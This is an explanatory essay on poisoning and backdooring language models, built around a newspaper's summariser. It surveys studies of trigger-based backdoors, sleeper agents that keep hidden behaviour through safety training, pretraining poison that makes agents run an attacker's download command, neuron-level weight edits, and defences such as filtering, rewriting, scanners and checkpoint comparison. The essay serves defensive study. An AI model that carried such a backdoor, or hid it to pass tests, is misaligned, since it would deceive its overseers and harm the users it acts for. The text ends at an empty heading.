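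Here $a$ and $c$ set how much the network resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The number $q$ is 1 if the clean examples involve the same task as the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives these values:

| Clean examples | Kind of clean data | Trait attached to the trigger |
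|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3% |
| 5,000 | Same task | 63% |
| 100,000 | Same task | 76% |
| 100,000 | Unrelated | 3% |

The last row matches an experiment by Clarke and colleagues. The model never answered in German when they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, and the effect weakened but remained when they replaced only half. Removing the names from every example also eliminated the German answers in all nine settings they tried. These results may explain why dilution usually weakens a poison. In an earlier study of subliminal learning that Clarke and colleagues cite, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the trait.

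Measurements inside two of the fine-tuned networks support the explanation. In the network trained only on poisoned lists, the internal numbers shifted slightly towards German whether or not the prompt contained the name. In the network trained on the mixture, they shifted strongly towards German when the prompt contained the name, and hardly at all otherwise.

The formula gets some things wrong. When the clean and poisoned examples involve exactly the same task, it predicts a peak at 50% poisoned, but the experiments with closely matched lists peaked at 30% or 35%. It also predicts that poisoned data alone never works in conversation, in any amount, but a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model learned the German trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists without clean data. Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis and did not fit its constants to their results.

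Nobody knows how often any of this happens outside the laboratory. Apart from the digit reader, the experiments used two small models, nearly always fine-tuned with LoRA, and data that the researchers built themselves. They didn't find the effect with a dataset of risky financial advice, because the poison already worked alone. In Souly's fine-tuning experiment, the refusals to untriggered requests may have served the same purpose as Clarke's clean lists. That would fit both results, but nobody has tested it by leaving the refusals out.

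### Filters

The simplest defence is to filter out low-quality examples before training. This works only if poisoned examples look worse than the rest, and an attacker can make sure they don't. Sun's group had one language model write the poisoned texts and a second rate how naturally the chosen word fitted in. They generated each text up to three times and kept the most natural version. A buyer who filtered the data with a similar model would be repeating a test the examples had already passed.

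A filter for harmful content works better when the content is openly harmful. OpenAI checks both customers' fine-tuning data and the resulting models. In Bowen's tests, these checks disabled GPT-4o and its smaller version after they had trained on the harmful answers. But when the researchers reworded the harmful examples slightly and mixed them into a dataset that was 98% harmless text, both the data and the model passed. GPT-4o then refused only 4% of harmful requests, down from 94%. The checks also let GPT-4o learn a near-maximal bias against Biden, although they blocked the smaller version. These tests are from 2024, and OpenAI may have improved its checks since.

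A filter that misses a small part of the poison may be nearly useless. Removing nine-tenths of Clarke's 5,000 poisoned lists would have left 500, enough to produce German answers 18% of the time. Removing another 100 would have stopped them. An engineer who doesn't know how much poison the data contained can't tell whether the filter has removed enough.

### Rewriting the data

Another approach is to rewrite every example in the hope of removing the poison. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite a poisoned training set before fine-tuning. In their best version, a program first finds similar examples in a trusted collection and gives them to the rewriting model as a guide. They compared this version with simpler rewriting and with defences that act later, using five known backdoor attacks that make a chat model comply with harmful requests when a trigger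 is present. They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average attack success rate, apparently with one attempt per prompt.

| Defence | What it requires | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | A second model and a trusted collection | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without them (three versions) | A second model | 40.2% to 42.9% |
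| Replacing suspicious tokens as the model writes (CleanGen) | A slower way of generating text | 49.0% |
| Changing the randomness of the output | A search for a good setting | 67.1% |
| Training for consistency between layers (CROW) | Clean examples and a changed training program | 68.6% |
| Storing the parameters less precisely | Nothing more | 71.5% |

Rewriting clearly did best on average, but attacks still succeeded almost a third of the time. Results also varied widely between models. CleanGen cut the success rate to 14.7% on one Qwen model, slightly lower than rewriting did, but only to 65.5% on a Llama model. CROW raised the rate on the same Qwen model from 68.7% to 76.1%.

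The extra time a defence takes is not a serious obstacle. In one test, training and evaluation took 4.7 minutes without a defence, 6.5 minutes with rewriting and almost 34 minutes with CleanGen.

Halloran and Bhatt also tried rewriting on poison without a trigger, modelled on the harmful answers in Bowen's experiment. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 72.0% after training on the poisoned set. Rewriting reduced this to 33.4%, still about 16 times the original rate.

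A rewriter guided by trusted examples is provably more likely to produce harmless text than one without them. The proof doesn't show how much more likely, and it concerns whether each rewritten text is harmless. The method assumes that the buyer has a trusted collection, which is a problem for a newspaper that bought data because it had none. It also uses another downloaded model, whose own slant could affect every summary.

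Rewriting might also remove the newspaper's house style along with the poison. In Halloran and Bhatt's tests, models trained on rewritten instructions did about as well or better on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure style. Clarke's number lists are an even harder case, because they contain nothing a rewriter could recognise as German.

### Training settings

Even a very small LoRA adapter can learn a hidden behaviour. In Clarke's experiments with Gemma 3, a rank-1 adapter learned the German trait, with rates similar to those at rank 64. Full fine-tuning also taught the behaviour, which is evidence that subliminal learning is not only an artefact of LoRA. Six of the nine fully fine-tuned models lost the trait later in training, but the researchers used different step sizes for the two methods, so this is weak evidence that full fine-tuning is safer.

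The method of updating the parameters made a larger difference. The usual optimisers adapt the step size to each parameter. With plain gradient descent, which uses the same step size for all of them, the model never answered in German. It may have learned less of everything, though, so an engineer would have to check that the model still learns the task before adopting plain gradient descent as a defence. In the bird-name experiment, plain gradient descent did pass on some of the 19th-century manner, with or without the name.

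Sun and colleagues made the attack much less effective with a simpler change, computing the loss on the instruction as well as the answer. Engineers often compute it only on the answer. This change isn't available with BART, whose loss covers only the summary.

### Examples that look harmless one at a time

All the defences applied to the data examine or rewrite one example at a time, so they fail when no individual example contains the harm, as sometimes happens.

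Bowen's one-sided news is the clearest case. Suppose a seller's pairs include 100 accurate summaries of articles that criticise a minister and none of articles that praise her. An editor who read the pairs one at a time would be right to approve each of them, because newspapers are allowed to publish critical articles. The collection is slanted because it leaves out favourable articles, and the editor could find that only by counting how many of each kind it contains.

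In Clarke's experiments, counting the poisoned examples would not have been enough either. An engineer might train a trial model on the seller's data alone before mixing it with the newspaper's own. With the German lists, the trial model would have shown no sign of a backdoor, but training on the mixture would have produced one. Deleting one example at a time would also fail to reveal the problem. In the regression model with 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, removing any single example changes the result by less than 0.01 percentage points. Removing all the clean examples reduces the effect from 76% to 3%, but no filter is designed to detect clean examples.

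This could in principle happen by accident. Suppose all the seller's pairs come from articles with one agency's dateline, the line giving a report's place and source, and the newspaper adds its own pairs, which lack that dateline. If the seller's summaries had a faint slant, the model could learn from the newspaper's good pairs to connect the slant with the dateline. No one has tested this with a summariser. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify an example's source before mixing data, but they have not tested this remedy.

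The engineer can at least test the model trained on the full mixture by adapting Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test for names. Instead of a name, the engineer would add or remove a feature found in only one supplier's pairs, such as a dateline, a byline or a way of formatting names. If the summaries differ in tone, the engineer can retrain without that supplier's pairs and see whether the difference goes away.

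## What a fine-tuned model inherits from its checkpoint

An engineer who suspects one supplier's pairs can retrain the summariser without them. The checkpoint is harder to leave out, because every version of the summariser starts from it. Anything a stranger has hidden in its parameters can survive the last training, even though the newspaper does that training itself on pairs it trusts. In experiments, clean fine-tuning weakened many backdoors but often failed to remove them, and in one recent study a backdoor worked much better after clean fine-tuning than before.

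### Why clean data may leave a backdoor alone

Suppose the checkpoint has a backdoor that makes a summariser praise a company whenever an article contains an odd phrase. If none of the newspaper's fine-tuning pairs contains that phrase, the model behaves like a clean one on all of them, so the backdoor adds nothing to the loss. Fine-tuning works by lowering that loss, so none of the pairs trains the model to stop praising the company when the phrase appears.

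The parameters behind the praise can still change, since the network also uses them for ordinary articles. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, write the effect of one clean training step on the backdoor as

$$L_P(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{FT}) - L_P(\theta) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}$$

Here $L_P$ is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger works reliably, $L_{FT}$ is the loss on the clean data, and $\eta$ is the step size. For example, a model might have two parameters, a step size of 0.1 and a backdoor gradient of $(2, 0)$. If the clean gradient is $(0, 3)$, the dot product is zero and the backdoor doesn't change. If the clean gradient is $(-1, 3)$, the backdoor's loss rises by 0.2, so the backdoor gets weaker. If it is $(1, 3)$, the loss falls by 0.2, so the backdoor gets stronger. Whether fine-tuning removes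 a backdoor therefore depends on how strongly the two tasks push the same parameters in opposite directions.

A rare trigger word makes a conflict less likely. Each token has its own list of numbers in the table at the start of the network, and the list for a token that never occurs in the clean data hardly changes. Kurita and colleagues expected fine-tuning to overwrite a trigger that is a common word. The newspaper's fine-tuning would probably weaken a slant attached to the prime minister's name, because hundreds of its pairs mention her in neutral terms, but it would have no such examples to counter a slant attached to a company that enters the news next year.

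With LoRA, the downloaded parameters don't change at all, so deleting the adapter brings the backdoor back in full.

### Poisoned weights and sleeper agents

Kurita and colleagues tested this on BERT. They poisoned the checkpoint and then fine-tuned it as a victim would, on film reviews labelled positive or negative. The attack succeeded if adding the trigger, a short meaningless string of letters, made the model label a negative review positive. In a clean model, the trigger did this to 4.2% of negative reviews. When the attacker had the victim's own training data, the rate rose to 100%, while the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed between 91.5% and 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for the clean model.

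An attacker would more often have to guess what data the victim will use. The attack still succeeded every time when restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp or Amazon stood in for the victim's data. With film reviews from another site, plain poisoning succeeded only 14.5% of the time and lowered the model's accuracy by almost ten points. The researchers then added a penalty for conflict between the two gradients in the formula, and success rose to 99.8% with almost no loss of accuracy. So an attacker can prepare a checkpoint so that the attack survives later training on clean data. But these models only had to choose between two labels, which is much easier to control than the wording of a summary.

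In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether safety training removes a backdoor. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) that backdoors that put security flaws into code stayed active through reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The flaws became slightly more frequent in one configuration, though this may have been noise.

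Hubinger's group also tried adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), this may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. That would be worse than not doing the training, because the model would keep the behaviour and pass more tests. This fits the argument about the loss, since training on inputs that resemble the trigger favours distinguishing them from the trigger itself.

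### Poison in the pre-training text

An attacker can poison a checkpoint without owning it, because developers collect much of their pre-training text from the web, where anyone can post. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, showed that the effects of poisoning a small fraction of this text can survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but they tested only what a chatbot wrote. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, later asked whether poison could also control an agent, a model whose output other software carries out as actions.

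Hu's team, which included researchers from Anthropic, pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. About half a million poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. The team assumed that the attacker could add text to the web but knew nothing about how the developer would train the model.

The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. They first did five passes of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples. Apart from some safety conversations, half of these examples were about using a terminal. They then did preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that a program could check.

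The hidden behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the model only has to learn one fixed command. The researchers tried two triggers. The first was a file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee there could easily type in an ordinary request. The second was a run of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page.

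The table gives the attack success rate after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs. In the columns for 32 attempts, an input counts as a success if the model wrote the attacker's command in at least one of them.

| Parameters | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Punctuation, 32 attempts | Punctuation, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
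| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts, because a working agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is fair for an agent that many people use all day. For a single request, the figure for one attempt is the relevant one. For the largest model, it is about half, compared with nine-tenths for 32 attempts.

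The backdoor also worked unevenly. If the 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same 10.9% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the input, about 97% of inputs would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Only 51.9% did, so the successes were concentrated on certain inputs and in certain training runs. That share ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across this model's runs. The largest model was more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%.

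The punctuation trigger was much weaker at every size. Its position made little difference, as the largest model's rate was 10.5% with the trigger in a block of surrounding text and 12.5% with it at a random place in the request. The file-path trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from its training text, so it had learned a general pattern instead of a list of paths.

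Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all the training, the poisoned models got the first word of a terminal command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the clean models never wrote it.

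### Stating a rule instead of showing it

The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some were conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and an assistant replied with the command, much as in Zhang's earlier work. Others looked like technical writing, such as a manual page or a note about a software change, and stated that the trigger goes with the command. With the file-path trigger and 32 attempts, the statements gave the largest model its 92.7%, while the conversations gave only 3.2%.

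Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a way of responding from conversations, and that later training on clean conversations can replace it. From statements, they suggest, the model learns something closer to a belief, which clean training doesn't address. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. In practice, filtering training text is harder because the more effective documents also look more normal.

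The minimum amount of poison needed is less clear. The researchers lowered the amount only for the punctuation trigger, using the largest model and one training run at each level. With 32 attempts, the success rate was 20.0% at the usual poisoning level of 0.1%, 0.8% with a tenth as much poison, and 1.4% with one two-hundredth as much, or 2,500 documents. The rate was presumably higher at the lowest level by chance. These results show that a trace of the backdoor can survive at very low poisoning levels, but not how many documents an attacker would need for a rate like 92.7%.

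The result matters less for a BART summariser than for an agent, because no software executes a summary and a slant isn't a fixed string that a model can memorise. Hu's team leaves open whether behaviour that varies with the input, such as a security flaw adapted to each program, would last as well. The risk would be more direct if the newspaper used an agent to fetch articles and publish summaries on its website.

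### When fine-tuning brings a backdoor out

Hu's models were least likely to write the attacker's command right after pre-training. With one attempt and the file-path trigger, the largest model wrote it 3.8% of the time at that stage and 48.7% of the time after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed that rate. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate from 0.1% to 14.1%.

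The tests probably missed the backdoor in the base model because they used the format of a conversation with a user, which a base model hasn't yet learned. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer requests with commands, and it could then act on what it had learned from the poisoned text. Testing the base model with a different prompt format might have revealed the backdoor earlier.

This delay was accidental, but an attacker could cause the same one deliberately with a backdoor that activates only after fine-tuning, and the engineer would see no difference. Kurita and colleagues defined the attacker's goal entirely by how the model behaves after the victim has fine-tuned it, so a poisoned checkpoint doesn't have to misbehave before then. The engineer therefore has to rerun the tests on the finished summariser, however well the downloaded checkpoint did on them.

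### Backdoors that fade

The best evidence for the cleansing effect of fine-tuning comes from Zhan and colleagues. Playing the attacker, they fine-tuned three Qwen programming models so that a certain comment in a file made the model send stored passwords to an outside server. Then, playing the developer, they trained the models for 3,000 steps on examples of successful software fixes, and then with reinforcement learning for 150 steps. Each figure below comes from 100 inputs with one attempt each. The last two columns are for backdoors that the researchers had strengthened before the developer's training.

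| Parameters | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after supervised fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the effect. More training on the same clean examples could lower the 7-billion-parameter model's rate further, but never to zero. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference, and when the trigger was near the start of the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues don't know why. It may be relevant that *RL's Razor* found reinforcement learning tends to change a model's behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning does.

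The researchers strengthened the backdoors by making the link between trigger and command firmer and reducing its conflict with clean training, the quantity in Kurita's formula. They needed none of the developer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a backdoor that would have faded to 20% stayed at 74%. An engineer can reasonably expect clean fine-tuning to weaken a carelessly planted backdoor, but not one designed with fine-tuning in mind.

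The two studies don't establish that poison in pre-training lasts longer than poison added afterwards, despite Hu's 92.7%. With one attempt per input, Hu's largest model scored 50.9% with the file-path trigger but only 1.8% with the punctuation, and that 1.8% is lower than any of Zhan's figures after supervised fine-tuning in the table. The studies also differ in models, tasks and the amount of poison.

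Other backdoors partly survive fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues took a model that revealed its system prompt when the input reached a certain length, and fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time, while the model sorted articles about as accurately as one fine-tuned from a clean checkpoint (91.55% versus 91.68%). Clean training almost eliminated the spin in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's ready-made summariser, so a newspaper's worst case may be a cruder behaviour than slant.

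Planting a backdoor can also lower a model's scores on unrelated tests. The original 30-billion-parameter model in Zhan's study solved 33.7% of the tasks on a software benchmark. After the researchers planted the backdoor, it solved 6.7%, and clean training did not repair the damage. A developer who compared that score with the published one would have had good reason to reject the checkpoint. But the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because the smaller models solved none of the tasks even before the backdoor was planted, and Hu's models showed no damage at all.

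### Cleaning a model on purpose

An engineer who suspects that an attacker has trained a hidden trigger into a checkpoint could try to remove it rather than rely on ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues tested a two-step method on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The engineer first trains the model to respond to a trigger they choose, then trains it to ignore that trigger. The second step is meant to make the model ignore the attacker's trigger too, even though the engineer doesn't know what it is.

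In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived or only weakened. In some cases, the attacker's trigger still worked but now produced the defender's response. After the second step, the attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

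These results are encouraging, but the researchers planted both kinds of backdoor in much the same way, which may have made it easier for one to replace the other. They also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that no longer acted on it. Retraining can damage a model's other abilities, so the engineer would have to check the summaries again.

### Checkpoints that copy private data

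An attacker can also build a checkpoint to steal the data that others use to fine-tune it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites Feng and Tramèr, who showed this in 2024.

Such a theft may be possible because, as with the word "bold", each training step adds a scaled copy of the example's internal numbers to some of the weights. Thousands of later steps normally obscure the copy, but an attacker could in principle design a checkpoint so that some copies survive. Someone could then recover part of the text by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. The company that runs the model could do this, and so could anyone else if the newspaper published its summariser.

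*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a different attack, which uses the program code that comes with a model and needs no special parameters. During training, the code looks for random-looking secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and prepares the model to output them later, character by character, when the attacker supplies a trigger. Training on the newspaper's own machines doesn't prevent this, because the malicious code runs there too.

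Published articles and their summaries contain few secrets, so the newspaper's present plan carries little risk. The risk would be much greater if it fine-tuned a chat model on reporters' notes, unpublished drafts or letters from readers. Keeping such material out of the training set would be safest, since even a clean model can memorise and repeat its training data.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

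Testing can reveal a backdoor only if the tester uses the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that learns to name capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user if the question starts with a certain short phrase. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so a tester would have to guess the phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token phrases, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 4,000 years.

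A scanner that Microsoft described in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. The Hacker News (2026) lists the signals it relies on:

- The model tends to have memorised its poisoned examples, and can reproduce parts of them, including the trigger.
- When the trigger is present, attention within the model concentrates on it in isolation, and the output becomes much less random than usual.
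- Incomplete or approximate versions of the trigger often work too, so the searcher doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

Together these make the search far smaller, because the scanner can start from text the model has memorised instead of every possible phrase. The people running it also don't need to know in advance what the hidden behaviour is.

According to AI News, the scanner needs the model's parameters and its tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), so a customer who only rents access to a model can't use it. The scanner doesn't repair models, and the main remedy for a flagged one is to discard it. It is designed for decoder-only models, so it doesn't cover BART. Its signals concern trigger phrases, and it's doubtful how well they would work for a topic, an emotional style or the length of an article, which offer no phrase to reconstruct.

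Researchers can also look for a backdoor with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. Probes take little compute to train, but they need examples of what they are supposed to find. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in recent Microsoft research, about 50 examples were enough for a simple classifier to tell inputs with a trigger from inputs without it. The classifier helped the attacker, who knows the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know it can't collect those examples.

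Steering, which means adding or subtracting features, has a similar limitation. OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona feature by comparing the model before and after the bad training. The newspaper's engineer could make that comparison only with a clean earlier version of the checkpoint.

### Comparing a checkpoint with its original

The Microsoft research that used those 50 examples was about Lazarus, a technique that puts a backdoor into a finished model without any training. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the researchers altered fewer than ten neurons (the individual units of a network) that had been almost inactive. These neurons then detected a trigger, which in one demonstration was a change in the date, and forced the model to write an attacker's command. The attacker needs to be able to change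 the stored parameters, which could happen through a stolen account or a badly protected storage system, so a model that a company has built for itself is exposed too.

Anyone who has the original file can easily find an edit like this, because Lazarus changes a few weights a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes most of them a little. Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with the model it is said to come from, before use and after every update. If the newspaper's engineer downloaded an adapted copy of BART, comparing it with Facebook's file would show where the two differ. If the company that runs the summariser agreed to hand over the file it uses, the engineer could also check that it is identical to the one the newspaper delivered.

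Microsoft also suggests having AI agents check for altered weights, which they noticed when the researchers asked them to look. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, and that an attacker could design an edit to get past the auditor. Both objections are sound, and Microsoft itself warns that a model can pass an audit and still be unsafe.

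More basically, the comparison needs a clean original. If the pre-training text was poisoned, even the first version of the file is affected, so there is no clean version to compare with. A backdoor planted by training on poisoned data would also be harder to spot than Lazarus, because its changes may look like those of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Proof of origin and proof of behaviour

Before comparing two files, the engineer has to be sure that the original is genuine. Software publishers' standard tools for this are hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different number. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If Facebook signed its BART checkpoint and the signature matched, the engineer would know that nobody had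 altered the file since then.

The engineer would still know nothing about how the model behaves. Facebook could sign a poisoned checkpoint in good faith if the poison had come in with the web text. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, also argues that signatures, hashes and records of a model's history make its origin more transparent but don't establish that its behaviour is safe. They are useful mainly because they rule out a substitution between the publisher and the newspaper and identify whom to ask if something goes wrong.

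People can also confuse the safety of a checkpoint's file format with the safety of its weights. Many older checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. The newer safetensors format is meant to prevent this, and scanners look for dangerous pickle files. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that these measures only deal with code that runs on loading. A safetensors file can still hold the weights of a backdoored model.

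The same paper also argues that no scanner can detect a conditional behaviour in the weights until the trigger appears. That is too strong, because Microsoft found signals of such behaviour and Lazarus is easy to spot beside an original. But the paper is right about the safe formats themselves, and an engineer whose download has passed a site's security scan should find out what the scan checked for.

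Microsoft is working on ways to verify both the origin and the behaviour of models on Foundry, its AI platform. According to iXBT, it plans to check where models come from, admit only trusted publishers and add cryptographic signatures. It is also developing tools for simulated attacks and automatic analysis of model weights to examine how models behave.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers created all the learned backdoors in this section. Microsoft told the press that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Two days after publishing the Lazarus research, it released another report, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The experiments are strong evidence that such attacks are possible, but none of them shows that criminals or governments have carried one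 out.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. A victim would have to notice the behaviour, trace it to the model and rule out an ordinary mistake, and nobody has a reason to look for a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared. But attackers usually choose the easiest method that works, and simpler methods than backdoors are available.

Attacks through code are well documented. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites a 2024 report by the security company JFrog about malicious pickle files on public model sites. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 somebody published two altered versions of Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents. They worked normally but also copied passwords and access keys from developers' computers. The package had more than 190,000 downloads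 a month, although that figure doesn't show how many people installed the altered versions. Three security companies found the malicious code, and the site that hosts the package blocked both versions.

The investigators could read that code and see what it did, which nobody can do with the weights of a summariser. The theft also matters for models because the stolen files included login details for Hugging Face. If any of these belonged to the publisher of a popular checkpoint and allowed uploads, the thief could replace the checkpoint with an altered one under the publisher's name. A newspaper that had recorded the hash of its earlier download would notice the change, but one downloading the model for the first time would have nothing to compare it with.

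## Who controls the data and the checkpoint

The newspaper depends on the publisher of its checkpoint and the seller of its pairs even if neither is an attacker. Both have made choices that shape its summaries, and it can undo only some of them. This suggests an argument that control over machine-written text lies upstream, with the people who make checkpoints and assemble data:

1. The checkpoint and the fine-tuning data largely determine how a text generator behaves.
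2. Few organisations can make a strong checkpoint.
3. Those who build on a checkpoint can't inspect either the checkpoint or the data.
4. Control therefore lies upstream.

Each premise is partly true, but the conclusion is too simple.

### Prompts, filters and the last person to train

Prompts and filters also shape what readers see. An editor can instruct a chat model to avoid adjectives about politicians, and a program can block any summary that contains a listed word. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes some of the censorship in R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to its parameters and some to filters that an operator puts around the model. With a closed model, outsiders can't tell which of the two is responsible.

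This objection implies that whoever runs the model has some control, and in the newspaper's case that is another company. But a prompt wouldn't help with BART, which doesn't follow instructions, and a poisoned GPT-3.5 still gave slanted answers when users asked it to avoid bias.

A bigger problem with the premise about data is that it partly undermines the conclusion. If a small amount of fine-tuning data can change a model's behaviour, then the last person to train it has a lot of control, and at the newspaper that person is its own engineer. People upstream have control only to the extent that the engineer trains on data they chose, or can't train away what is already in the checkpoint.

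### A four-month lead

The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a newspaper doesn't have to buy from the companies that pay for them. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026), Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks and found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

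Scores for individual models are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 (range 148 to 159), and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 (range 155 to 166). The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

The short lag is good evidence against the fear that only closed companies will have capable models. It is weaker evidence about how many organisations can make open checkpoints, because it measures only how late those checkpoints arrive. Many of the strong open checkpoints in Epoch AI's data come from a handful of Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

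Those companies are also under the same government. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. All six Chinese models failed, scoring from 0 to 6 out of 10. The ten-point scale is coarse, but the result suggests that a buyer could switch between these suppliers and still get much the same slant.

The premise matters less for the newspaper's summariser. BART has been available since 2019 and small models are cheap to pre-train, so the newspaper can choose among many adequate checkpoints, although it can only avoid the faults it can notice.

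### Data that anyone can read

The newspaper's editors can inspect some of the data, because they can read the pairs they bought. Some developers also publish all their training data. The Allen Institute for AI released the pre-training text of its OLMo models and the fine-tuning data of another model, Tulu 3.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used public training data to test an automated search they had built for topics that a model refuses to discuss. They first tried it on Tulu 3, whose safety data covers 36 topics, and the search found more than four-fifths of them. They had no such list to check the results against for Claude, GPT, Gemini or Llama, whose developers have left their preference data largely undocumented.

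Public data doesn't make a model easy to understand, though. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 17,000 years to get through Dolma's three trillion tokens. A program can search them quickly, but the newspaper can't learn from a search how any article affected the model. Open data is much better evidence of what went into a model than of how the model will behave. For example, a model learned to answer in German from lists of numbers that contained no German.

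### Choosing, seeing, retraining and withdrawing

Control includes the power to choose the training data, see it, retrain the model and withdraw access to it. Who holds each power depends on how the newspaper gets its model. A fine-tuning service (right-hand column) trains the provider's own model on a customer's examples and rents out the result.

| Power | Open-weight checkpoint | Fine-tuning service |
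|---|---|---|
| Choose the pre-training data | Publisher | Provider |
| Choose the fine-tuning data | User | Customer, within the provider's rules |
| See the pre-training data | Usually only the publisher | Only the provider |
| See the fine-tuning data | User | Customer and provider |
| Retrain the model | Anyone with the hardware | Provider, and the customer while the service lasts |
| Withdraw access | Nobody, once the user has a copy | Provider |

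A fully open model such as OLMo differs from other open-weight models in one row, since anyone can see its pre-training data.

A newspaper may be free to retrain R1 but have no realistic way to do so, because the model needs too much hardware. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, while BART's 406 million fit easily on one graphics card.

A publisher that has released a checkpoint can delete the download page, but not the copies other people have already made. Its licence can limit what users may do with the checkpoint, but the publisher would have to enforce those limits in court. A provider that offers the model only as a service can end access by switching off the server.

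### Renting a fine-tuned model

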